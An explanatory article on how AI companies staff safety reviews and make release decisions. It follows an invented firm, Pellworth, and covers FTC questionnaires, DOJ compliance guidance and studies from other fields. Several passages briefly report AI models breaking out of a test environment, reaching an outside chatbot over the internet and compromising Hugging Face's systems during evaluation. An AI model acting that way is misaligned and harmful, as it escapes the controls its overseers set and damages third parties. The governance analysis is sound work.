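# Who reviews AI risk in companies and who decides on release: staffing, reporting lines and accountable roles

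## How does a company review an AI product, and who takes part?

In a safety review, an AI company finds, measures and judges the risks of an AI system before and after release. The release decision is whether to make the system available to the company's own staff, to selected customers or to the public. AI models need a safety review because they pick up their abilities from large amounts of training data, rather than from instructions written line by line, so their makers learn what they can do mostly by testing them. Some of the abilities they find are unwelcome, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a toxin.

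Companies in other industries have a routine for reviewing a product's risk. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, measure the product's risk and compare the two. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and measure again, until the risk is acceptable or they give up the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares this routine with practice in AI. Leading AI developers have written their own versions, called safety frameworks, which are published policies that set thresholds, safeguards and decision rules for severe risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers treat a threshold as the point beyond which they do not release a product, while others treat it as the point at which stricter safeguards apply.

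Neither approach settles who does what. That is easiest to see by following one release through one company.

### One release at Pellworth

Pellworth is an invented company of 400 people. It trains its own models and sells businesses an assistant that writes software and runs it on the customer's machines. The head of research runs the training, and the head of product runs the assistant business. Fourteen people work on safety, six of them as testers, and the head of safety reports to the head of research. The chief executive answers to a board, which has a risk committee of two outside directors. A new model finished training in early March. The launch date is 12 May, and the sales team has already promised that date to the largest customer.

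| Step | Who does the work | Who must be consulted | Who decides | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Six testers | Outside specialists in biology and computer security | Head of safety, on whether the model has reached a threshold | Head of research, by withdrawing the model |
| Safeguard tests | Product engineers build, testers attack | Head of security | Head of product, on which safeguards to include | Head of product |
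| Risk report | Head of safety | General counsel, head of security | Head of safety, on the findings | Nobody |
| Recommendation | Review group: heads of safety and security, general counsel | Head of product | The group, on its advice | Nobody |
| Approval | Chief executive | Review group | Chief executive | Chief executive; risk committee, within five days |
| Monitoring | Operations engineers | Head of safety | Head of product, on repairs | Engineer on duty, at once; chief executive, for good |

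In the capability tests, the testers try to draw out the most dangerous things the model can do. They give it tools and many attempts, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company plans to comply with AI laws, treats the result of one round of such testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has also counted models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Pellworth soon needs a rule of this kind. Its threshold for hacking ability is breaking into 12 of 40 test programs, and the model breaks into 11. The head of safety decides that this is close enough to count as reaching the threshold, so the model now needs stronger safeguards.

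Product engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add a filter to block those it fails to refuse. The testers then try to get past both safeguards and succeed in 9 of 200 attempts. The engineers make repairs, and in the next round the testers succeed twice, both times with the same trick. The testers ask for two more weeks to find out how widely the trick works, which would push the launch to 26 May.

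The head of safety puts all this in the risk report, along with a judgement of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The most demanding form of such a report is a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and calls them an aspiration for AI, because it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues are warier because a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and they think relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

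Whatever its form, the report should record how the decision was made. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to record which safeguards they considered and the reasons for their choices. OpenAI has committed to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. At Pellworth, the report therefore includes the testers' request for two weeks and the answer they get.

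The review group can recommend something between yes and no, such as a release in stages or to a few customers first. At Pellworth, the group advises the chief executive to wait the two weeks or, failing that, to start with ten customers the company knows well. After reading the report, the chief executive launches to everyone on 12 May, with extra monitoring.

Monitoring means watching how people use the product and acting on any problems found. Warnings can come from automatic detection, staff, users, regulators or the press, all of which OpenAI lists as channels in its plan. If the risk proves unacceptable, the company can still recall the model. Nothing happens in Pellworth's first month, but that doesn't show whether the two weeks would have been wasted.

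### Doing, owning, advising and answering

A phrase like "responsible for safety" mixes four roles together. The testers do the work, and the review group advises. The head of product is the risk owner, who runs the activity that creates the risk and has to keep it under control while the assistant is on sale. The chief executive made the decision and answers for it to the board and perhaps to a court.

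At Pellworth, the head of safety cannot change the assistant's features, price or launch date. People outside a company tend to assume from the title that the head of safety owns the risk. If the company also treats that person as the owner, an accident will be blamed on someone who had asked for more time and been refused.

In his course notes *Responsible AI by Design*, the computer scientist Frank Rudzicz (2025) proposes a quick check of whether a company can put one person's name next to a consequential decision. If it cannot, he writes, it has a governance process but no accountability. The notes include a common type of chart that shows who does the work, who is accountable, who advises and who is kept informed in each phase of a product's life. For deployment, a platform engineer does the work, security staff and lawyers advise, and the product owner is accountable. The accountable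 role in that chart thus covers both owning the risk and answering for the decision. This suits a company where the product owner makes the decision, but it would be misleading at Pellworth, where the head of product now has to manage the risks of a launch that the chief executive ordered.

The advisory role is the easiest for companies to leave vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 set of ratings, quotes Amazon's framework, under which the testing team reports worrying results to named executives and "senior leadership" makes the final decision. "Senior leadership" would fail Rudzicz's check because it is not one name. Amazon scored 10% in the ratings on whether it had designated people to advise and challenge management, because its framework mentions reviews by several parties but no clear duty to challenge. Some companies make challenge a separate job by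 adopting the three lines model, which divides risk work among risk owners, a risk function that questions their decisions, and internal auditors who check both.

### Who can hold up a launch

What the head of safety could do about the launch on 12 May depended on four features of Pellworth's organisation.

A reporting line links an employee to the superior who sets their tasks, pay and future in the company. The head of safety reports to the head of research, whose model is under review. An escalation route lets an employee raise a concern at a higher level without going through their own superior. The head of safety has a direct route to the risk committee. The six testers have no such route, so they can raise concerns only through the head of safety.

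An approver is the person or body whose consent a release needs. At Pellworth that is the chief executive alone. A veto is the power to stop a release. Every approver therefore has a veto, but a body can hold a veto without being an approver, as Pellworth's risk committee does. The chief executive must give the committee five days' notice of a launch, and it can forbid the launch in that time. If the two directors on the committee are travelling or do not respond, the launch goes ahead, which it could not do if the committee were an approver.

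The head of product and the engineer on duty can also call a halt, as the table shows, but neither has a veto because the chief executive can overrule them.

The head of safety wrote the report, sat in the review group, argued for two more weeks and, after losing the argument, used the escalation route. The committee read the report and let the five days run out. The head of safety never had the power to delay the launch. The committee did, but its members run no tests, so its veto is of little use unless someone tells them about problems. They knew about the trick only because the head of safety had written to them.

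### Why the pressure gathers at the release decision

A bad result in March does Pellworth little harm because the engineers have two months to fix the problem before launch. By May, the company has paid for the training and promised a launch date, and everyone in the room knows what it could lose from the same result.

Safety work takes money, time and computing power. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the security of the computers on which it trains and tests them. OpenAI wrote that this work "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Such expenses and delays show up immediately in budgets and schedules. The harm that a delay might prevent is uncertain and may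 come much later, and much of it may fall on people who never bought the product.

An invented example shows how a company's decision can change when other people bear most of the damage from an accident. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost Pellworth $2 million in lost sales and lower the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so the delay is worthwhile for society as a whole. But if Pellworth would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected saving is $500,000, and the delay would leave it $1.5 million worse off. Pellworth would break even only if it expected to bear 40% of the damage. The delay is also hard to defend internally because the sales team can document the lost sales, while the reduction in risk is a guess.

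Companies do sometimes wait. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot over the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. But OpenAI was responding to an incident that had already happened, while the head of safety at Pellworth had only a suspicion and two successful attacks out of 200.

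### Release to the company's own staff

Pellworth's table does not list the day its own engineers began using the model. The head of research gave them access the morning after training ended, three weeks before the capability tests were complete, and did not need anyone's consent to do so.

Giving a model to a company's own staff is also a release, and in some ways a riskier one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it, and notes that staff often use versions that comply with any request. Such a system may also get permissions that no customer's copy would have, such as reading the company's private code or starting training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats staff use as a separate stage between research and outside release. 日本時事新聞 reports that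 a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a major change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, internal Slack messages and the company's source code. Harm can occur even before staff use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that models still under internal evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

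Companies have often reviewed internal releases late. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies, one said outside testers had finished only after broad internal deployment, and another said only some of the outside tests had been done before that stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that internal deployment appeared to have no governance. That has begun to change. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had introduced a mandatory alignment test for its Astra model, to check whether it behaves as its developers intend before wider use by staff. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Still, Ziosi and colleagues judged in April 2026 that far less was known about how companies decide on internal releases than on external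 ones.

Pellworth could add the missing row by moving some of the capability tests forward and naming an approver for staff use. The head of research is the obvious candidate because they know the model best, but they also have an interest in approving it because their engineers are waiting for it.

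## What do regulators ask about the people who assess AI risk?

Pellworth's customers cannot tell from its website that the chief executive alone approved the May launch, or that only six people tested the model. A regulator can compel a company to disclose this information. The most detailed public questions come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. It sent one set to OpenAI in 2023 and another to seven makers of companion chatbots in 2025.

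### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The FTC meant the first set to stay private, but the Washington Post published a partly redacted copy on 13 July 2023. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive practices in handling personal data, or in exposing consumers to harm, including harm to their reputations. In *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), the law firm Mintz counted 49 inquiries and requests for 17 classes of documents. The trade news site CIO Dive described the 49 inquiries as multipart requests.

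The FTC told OpenAI to describe in detail the "policies and procedures" it used to assess a new language model product's risk and safety before release, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI facing FTC investigation over potentially deceptive business practices* (2023).

In 2023, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) compiled a list of questions that companies should be ready to answer, drawn from regulators' investigations and guidance on AI. The questions on risk assessment cover who takes part in assessing AI risks and in judging whether the company has reduced them enough to release the product. They also cover those people's roles, reporting structures, titles, departments and relevant expertise. The IAPP noted that the FTC had asked extensively about staffing, and suggested that this reflected the adage that people are policy and process.

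Pellworth would find the item on reporting structures the most awkward, because it would have to disclose that its head of safety reports to the head of research. Two more questions on the IAPP's list are also hard to answer with a policy document: in which cases the company released a model after the risk assessment, and in which cases it did not. A company that has never withheld a model would have to answer "none" to the second.

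According to the list, a company should also be able to name the roles that handle complaints, the offices that manage the risks of outside firms building on its model, and the staff who can see users' personal data. Alston & Bird, another law firm, found that the FTC had also asked OpenAI about the individuals involved in training its models and about oversight of that training. The IAPP also took questions from European data protection authorities, but those from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and Italy's Garante mostly concern personal data, children's access and explanations to the public.

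More than three years later, no outcome of the 2023 investigation seems to have become public. Readers can infer little from this about how the FTC judged OpenAI's answers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, the public rarely learns that such an investigation exists until the FTC closes it or takes action, and many end without action. Mintz expected fines or a consent decree, a settlement that binds the company to certain conduct, if the FTC found a breach.

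### The 2025 order to makers of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies. This time it published the text. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines an AI companion broadly, as a program that uses generative AI to simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. It contains 23 numbered requests, called specifications, most of which concern users, revenue, children and data. These are the ones about staff:

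| Specification | Part of the work | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The whole company | Total number of employees, and the division, title and number of those working on trust and safety, companion development, AI ethics, AI training, testing or monitoring, user engagement, or similar topics |
| 12.c | Setting the standards for release | Job titles, technical expertise and professional credentials of the people principally engaged, and whether they work for the company or a third party |
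| 12.d.iii | Each assessment before release | Job titles, technical expertise and professional credentials of the people principally involved |
| 12.d.vii | Approval of each version | Job title and areas of expertise of whoever was responsible for approving deployment |
| 13 | Monitoring after release | Job titles, technical expertise and professional credentials |
| 14 | Considering and testing safeguards after release | Job titles, technical expertise and professional credentials |
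| 15.b | Writing and applying the product's rules | Job titles, technical expertise and professional credentials |
| 17 | Complaints | All documents on concerns that employees, agents or contractors raised about harms, safeguards or personal data |

Specification 3 counts trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse and harm on a product, alongside staff who work on user engagement. The FTC can therefore compare how many people try to keep users talking with how many check whether long conversations hurt them. The comparison is rough because the company may define its divisions as it likes, and a designer who works on both could appear under either heading.

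Specification 12.d applies to the first version of each product and to every later version with materially different or improved features. A company has to answer for each version separately rather than describe its usual approval process. For each one, it must give the deployment date, the harms it looked for, the thresholds it used, the safeguards it rejected and why, and who approved it.

The FTC's 2025 order left out some things that the IAPP had listed two years earlier. Its staffing questions don't cover whom the reviewers report to. Specification 3 requires organisational charts, but only enough to show the corporate structure, which a company could read as its parents and subsidiaries. The FTC also did not ask who could veto a release or whether any reviewer had voted against it. Companies would disclose dissent, if at all, in their answers about employee concerns under Specification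 17.

### An investigation and a study

The two sets of questions rest on different legal powers. OpenAI received a civil investigative demand, which ArentFox Schiff compares to a subpoena issued before a lawsuit. The FTC uses such demands to find out whether a company has broken the law, in this case Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. To issue one, the FTC must have reason to believe the recipient has evidence of such a practice.

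The chatbot companies received orders under section 6(b) of the same act, which lets the FTC study an industry without suspecting anyone of a breach. The companies still had to answer within 45 days, and an official who prepared or supervised the report had to swear to it. Federal law provides penalties for failing to file or for filing a false report. Under the first specification, each company had to give the name and position of whoever prepared the answers, so the FTC knows whom to contact about any errors.

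A study normally ends in a published report, such as the FTC's January 2025 report on partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers (FTC, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that the process often takes years. In June 2026, nine months after the orders went out, MLex (2026) described the report on chatbots as still forthcoming, so the FTC had not yet published any findings on staffing. The finished report may not identify which companies had weak arrangements, because the FTC publishes confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. Readers might learn, for example, that three of the seven companies had approvers with no background in safety, but not which companies they were.

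The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that the agency's chatbot study would also inform its enforcement strategy, although he signalled a cautious start. A company answering a 6(b) order therefore cannot safely assume that its answers will be used only for a report.

### What an investigator can do with job titles

In most of the staffing questions in its 2025 order, the FTC asked for titles, not names. Where it wanted a name, it used the word "identify", which it defined to include a person's name, title, email address and usernames. But a title and a date are enough for an investigator to start with. Once an investigator knows that Pellworth's chief executive approved the version of 12 May, they can look for what the chief executive wrote and received in the days before. The order's definition of a document covers drafts, chat messages, Slack posts and work-related material on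 employees' own devices.

Those messages would show investigators whom to question. The chief executive can explain the decision but may know little about the tests. The head of safety wrote the risk report and lost the argument over it. The testers know how they broke through the safeguards and why they wanted two more weeks. Without the staffing answers, an investigator might start with whichever executive speaks publicly about safety, who may have had no part in the release.

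Regulators can also compare staff numbers with a company's public claims. Suppose Pellworth's website promised that "a large team of dedicated experts" tests every model. Its answer to Specification 3 would show 14 safety staff among 400 employees (3.5%), and only six of the 14 are testers. Pellworth would have to explain what it meant by "large", though the numbers would not prove deception, since six good testers may be enough for one model. ArentFox Schiff pointed out that answers about safety can be used in enforcement if they contradict a company's public statements.

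Specification 17 matters most for finding out whether a warning reached the approver. An investigator can compare the employees' concerns with the approval date and trace each one up the reporting line. At Pellworth, this would lead from the testers' request through the risk report and the review group's advice to the chief executive, who read it all and launched anyway. The chief executive would have to justify that decision. At another company, a middle manager might never have passed the warning on. The approver could then honestly say that nobody had mentioned a problem, and the investigator would want to know how the company had let that happen.

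### Two answers from Pellworth

Pellworth makes a coding assistant, so suppose that the FTC asked it the question in Specification 12.d.vii as part of some later inquiry. A good answer might read:

> The chief executive has expertise in corporate finance and software sales, but none in computer security, biology or model testing. The chief executive approved the version for all customers on 7 May and gave the board's risk committee five days' notice. The committee could have forbidden the launch but did not. Before deciding, the chief executive read the risk report and the advice of the heads of safety and security and the general counsel, who recommended waiting two weeks or starting with ten customers. In March, the head of research, whose expertise is in machine learning, gave our engineers access to the model, which did not require approval.

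An evasive one might read:

> Pellworth's senior leaders approved the deployment after a rigorous review by a team with extensive experience in engineering, security, law, product and safety.

Nothing in the evasive answer is clearly false, so the penalty for false reports would be hard to apply. The chief executive is part of the senior leadership, and people with all those kinds of experience did take part. But the FTC asked for a job title, and Pellworth gave only "senior leadership." Pellworth also pooled everyone's experience, which hides that the one person who decided had no background in security. A reader would assume that the reviewers had agreed, because the answer mentions approval and review together.

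The good answer contains more than 12.d.vii requires. A cautious lawyer would cut it to the first two sentences, and it would still be honest and complete. The company would disclose much of the rest in other answers. Item 12.d.vi requires a company to list the safeguards it considered and explain why it rejected any of them. A launch limited to ten customers counts as a safeguard, because the order's definition includes any strategy or action designed to reduce harm. The company might not disclose the March access, because the order does not define deployment. A company could reasonably read the word as release to the public and leave out access by its own staff.

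### New demands in 2026

The FTC has since moved from studying chatbots to investigating the leading developers. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that it had opened that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency is also looking at METR, an outside organisation that tests AI companies' models. Approvers rely partly on evidence from outside testers, so questions about who did the testing have to cover them as well as a company's own staff.

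On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to make top executives testify, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An agency at that stage needs to know who approved what in order to choose the right witnesses.

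State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce state consumer protection laws. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of them, 42 according to Tom's Hardware (2026), served a subpoena on OpenAI. Political Wire (2026) quoted the Wall Street Journal's list of subjects, which includes advertising, health data, sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear) and "company policies". The Next Web (2026) also mentioned testing before product releases. Neither of these two accounts lists staffing, though a request for policies and testing could well cover the rules for approving a release. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would respond constructively and already had measures to protect its users (Fortune, 2026).

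The states may have an easier case to make than a consumer suing over an injury. The Innovation Attorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, explains that these laws do not require an attorney general to prove harm to any specific consumer, only that a company engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. Evidence of how a company made its decisions is valuable under that test. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Tom's Hardware reports that the state accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. To prove this, Florida would have to show who gave the warnings, who received them and what the approver knew.

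Alabama opened its own investigation in August, after joining a multistate letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces an inquiry into the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". This wording is odd, because the investigation should establish whether OpenAI had oversight and who exercised it.

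The EU's AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose AI models, does not seem to have published similar questions in 2026. Privacy and online safety regulators do not seem to have done so either.

### Are the questions too burdensome, and are they lawful?

The 2025 order requires a large amount of information going back to January 2022, including monthly user figures by age group and copies of complaints on many subjects, with personal details removed. A company that had materially changed one chatbot every month over that period would have had about 45 approvals to list by September 2025.

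The FTC reduced the burden on companies by encouraging them to propose narrower searches, accepting incomplete answers if they explained the gaps, and in many places asking only for documents "sufficient to show" a point. The staffing questions are among the easiest to answer, since a company that records each approval when it happens can copy the titles from a list. Answering will take much more work if the company keeps no such records, but the FTC would have good reason to want to know that they are missing.

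The objection about legal authority is more serious. In a September 2023 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023), Senator Ted Cruz told Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, that the agency's demand to OpenAI rested on theories beyond its powers and would regulate protected speech. He wrote that the FTC had traditionally acted on harm from a product's use, not on its design. He objected to a newspaper article in which Khan argued for pursuing the firms that make AI tools as well as the scammers who use them, and compared that approach to regulating the design of mobile phones to enforce the do-not-call registry. He also asked whether the FTC had evidence that OpenAI had violated Section 5 before it sent the demand.

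That last question sets too high a standard. By Cruz's own account of the law, the FTC needs only reason to believe that a company has evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice, not evidence that the company has already broken the law. His examples concern training data, filters and users' prompts, not the people who review a product. Questions about those people bear directly on whether a company's public claims about safety are true, which is ordinary FTC business. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, had told an IAPP conference that April that the agency's general position was that existing law already covers generative AI and that unpredictability is rarely a defence. Two years later, the three Republican commissioners who approved the chatbot orders asked about staff in great detail, under a power that requires no suspicion.

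Regulators can ask about the people who assess AI risk without having grounds to punish the company. *Generative Uh-Oh?* (Arnold & Porter, 2023) points out that a practice is unfair only if it meets three tests, one of which is that its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the harm. Pellworth would not violate Section 5 merely because a chief executive with no technical background approved a launch. The FTC would have to connect that fact to an injury or a misleading claim.

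Cruz is more persuasive about how such questions affect companies that never receive them. The IAPP advised companies to build their governance with regulators' questions in mind, though it acknowledged that courts had yet to test much of the regulators' thinking. If companies follow that advice, a questionnaire can change how they organise themselves before any legislature has voted, but it may change the wrong things. Pellworth could improve its answers to every staffing question in the 2025 order by hiring more testers with better credentials, and still leave its head of safety reporting to the head of research with no power to delay a launch.

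## Why ask about people when a company has written policies?

Pellworth has a written release policy, which a regulator could read in an hour. The FTC asked other companies about their staff as well as their policies. The IAPP explained such questions by citing the adage that people are policy and process, and added that "without professionals to implement them, policies are meaningless".

A policy that nobody carries out is still a promise to customers, and the FTC can treat a broken promise as evidence of deception, so the adage is too strong. But it does contain a better argument, which is older than AI.

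### A saying from Washington

The political version is "personnel is policy". The earliest printed use that Popik cites in *Personnel is policy* is a November 1981 newspaper column by M. Stanton Evans, who called it an "oft-neglected rule of government". Ronald Reagan had been president for ten months, and his conservative supporters thought moderates had taken too many jobs in his administration. One of them, the publisher Richard Viguerie, said a few months later that "you can't have Reaganism without Reaganites".

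In *Personnel is policy*, Faulkner, the personnel director of Reagan's 1980 campaign, recalls a team that worked out which twelve positions actually ran the Department of Commerce, so that the new administration could fill those first. An investigator at an AI company has much the same task, because the people who decide on a release may not have "safety" in their titles.

The saying is still in use. The Heritage Foundation's *Personnel Is Policy* (2001) argued that good policies need "good, capable, and committed personnel" to write and defend them. *Personnel Is Policy* (2025), a study of how the US government is organised, notes that Republicans under Eisenhower complained that they had only around 70,000 federal jobs to hand out.

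In Washington, the saying is largely about loyalty, because a president wants officials who share the president's goals. The IAPP used its version to mean that an organisation needs enough people to do the work. Safety review needs enough people too, but a reviewer who always wanted what the chief executive wanted would be useless. The saying applies to AI companies as a description of how organisations behave, but much less well as advice on whom to hire.

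### What a policy leaves open

A written policy leaves some questions to judgement. The outcome therefore depends on the skill, time and incentives of the person who exercises that judgement, and a regulator who has read only the policy cannot predict it.

Pellworth's threshold of 12 test programs is precise, but the policy still leaves a lot to judgement. It does not fix how many attempts the testers make or which tools they give the model, and careless testing might have produced a score of 6. The head of safety also had to decide what to do about a score of 11. Pellworth could write stricter rules that settle all of this in advance, but someone would still have to choose the numbers, and the next model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to list. Other rules leave almost nothing to judgement, such as the requirement that the chief executive give the committee five days' notice.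 So the claim is true of much of safety review today, mostly because the work is new, and it should become less true as parts of the work become routine.

Sometimes nobody exercises the judgement a written policy calls for. Pellworth's risk committee, for example, let its five days to review the launch run out, although on paper the board had reviewed it.

Testers are more likely to miss a flaw when they have less time. Suppose each attempt at a trick has an independent 1% chance of getting past Pellworth's safeguards. Testers who make 200 attempts have an 87% chance of seeing the trick work at least once (1 − 0.99^200). If the company cuts the team so that it can make only 50 attempts, the chance falls to 39%. The policy, which requires testers to attack the safeguards before release, is the same in both cases. More skilled testers would do better with 50 attempts by choosing more promising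 ones.

Incentives are harder to measure. Pellworth's head of safety counted an 11 as reaching the threshold, although the head of research, who sets the head of safety's pay, would have preferred the opposite decision. Someone more worried about a bonus could have called the same result a pass without breaking any rule.

But the May launch showed a gap in this argument. Reviewers' skill, time and incentives to be honest change the result only if the reviewers have some power over it or the approver listens to them.

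### How prosecutors look for a "paper program"

When US federal prosecutors investigate a company for a crime, they assess its compliance programme, the staff, rules and controls meant to keep the company within the law. Their assessment affects whether they prosecute or settle, the size of any fine and what the company has to do afterwards. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three basic questions to answer. Is the programme well designed? Is it "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively"? Does it work in practice?

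Documents get their due under the question about design. Prosecutors check whether the company has a code of conduct, whether employees can find and search the policies, and even whether the company tracks which policies they open. Then they have to find out whether all this is only a "paper program", and here most of the questions concern people. Pellworth would have to give some uncomfortable answers about its safety staff:

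| What prosecutors ask | Pellworth's answer |
|---|---|
| Where in the company does the function sit, and why? | Under the head of research, because the first testers were researchers |
| Has the company stopped or changed a deal because of the function's concerns? | It added monitoring to the May launch; it has never stopped one |
| Has it refused requests for resources, and on what grounds? | Yes, two more weeks of testing, because of the launch date |
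| Do directors meet the function without senior management present? | No; the head of safety can write to the risk committee |
| Do people with approval authority have training, and do they know when to escalate a concern? | The chief executive has had no training |

The department wrote these questions with compliance officers in mind, but several also cover other "control functions", which could include a safety team if the suspected crime involved an unsafe product.

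Prosecutors also look at staff turnover, at whether the company can cancel an executive's bonus after misconduct, and at whether it spends far more on technology to find business than on technology to find risks. At an AI developer, the natural comparison would be computing power. The department describes its questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula" and accepts that a small company may have fewer resources and less formal processes. Pellworth could fairly use that to explain why it has no separate compliance department, but it would be a poor explanation for refusing the two weeks.

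Companies have a strong reason to care about the answers. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice adopted one corporate enforcement policy for all its divisions. JD Supra's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes effective compliance programmes as still central to a favourable outcome. In October of that year, the head of the department's Criminal Division, Tysen Duva, told a conference that boards and top executives must approve ample resources for compliance (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*).

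On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for cases involving companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the Trump administration now calls "Super Intelligence". Attorney General Todd Blanche set it out in a memo that supplements the 2024 document and keeps its three questions. Robinson (2026) gives the fullest account in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. Under the memo, if a company has handed work to an AI system, prosecutors should examine what the company permitted, who was responsible for oversight and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks. They should also check whether the company's records can be used to reconstruct reliably the instructions and warnings people gave and the decisions they made.

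Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that Blanche's memo also warns that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" are not enough by themselves to show that a programme is effective. A rule written in a prompt but not enforced has the same weakness as a paper program. Smalley also reports that prosecutors will consider how well a company's leaders appear to understand the risks of AI, so Pellworth's chief executive might want to prepare for questions about them.

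The memo creates no new legal duties, and prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct. The scheme is limited even more by covering only crime. Pellworth could release a dangerous product without breaking any criminal law, and prosecutors would have no reason to look at its staffing.

### The FTC's warning about cutting staff

Consumer protection law applies more broadly, and an FTC attorney had applied the same reasoning to AI in 2023. Michael Atleson, of the agency's advertising division, published *The Luring Test* on the FTC's blog on 1 May. The post was mostly about chatbots that steer people into harmful decisions, but he also wrote that it was perhaps not the best time for AI companies to dismiss staff who worked on ethics and responsibility. If the FTC made inquiries and a company wanted to show that it had assessed its risks properly,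 he wrote, such cuts "might not be a good look". Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about unfair AI practices* (2023) reported this remark alongside Microsoft's decision in March to lay off its ethics and society team.

A staff blog post has no legal force, and Atleson worded the warning mildly. But the post was a fair guide to what the FTC would ask OpenAI in a demand that became public ten weeks later.

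Atleson reasonably treated a cut in review staff as evidence against the company, because a company that dismisses its reviewers and keeps its policy is less able to carry it out. But a company can also close a central team because it has moved the work and the people into the product groups, and the number of dismissals does not distinguish the two cases. The steps Atleson said would look better involved both documents and people: risk assessments that account for foreseeable later uses, and training for staff and contractors.

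### What studies of other workplaces found

The Justice Department chose its questions from topics its prosecutors had often found relevant. Their experience has some value, but prosecutors see only companies already in trouble, so their experience cannot show that better-staffed companies do less harm. The closest evidence comes from employment and surgery.

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared the measures that American employers had taken to get more women and black men into management. They surveyed 708 private workplaces and matched the answers to staff figures that employers filed with the federal government from 1971 to 2002. Measures that made someone responsible for progress had the broadest effect. Where a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds of being a manager rose by 19% for white women, 27% for black women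 and 12% for black men. Training managers to recognise their biases was among the least effective measures, but it worked better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible.

Kalev and her colleagues found that it helps to make the goal somebody's job. But their study was not an experiment, and an employer that appoints a committee may have become more serious about the problem in other ways at the same time. The study also doesn't fully separate people from written policies, because one of the measures it counted as assigning responsibility was an affirmative action plan, which is a written document.

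The best-known evidence in favour of a document comes from *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009). The study tested a 19-item list that an operating team goes through aloud, with items such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. It compared 3,733 patients in eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 patients afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

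Hospitals in many countries adopted the list. Ontario's government made hospitals report publicly on their use of it, and they reported using it nearly always. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in a three-month period afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed.

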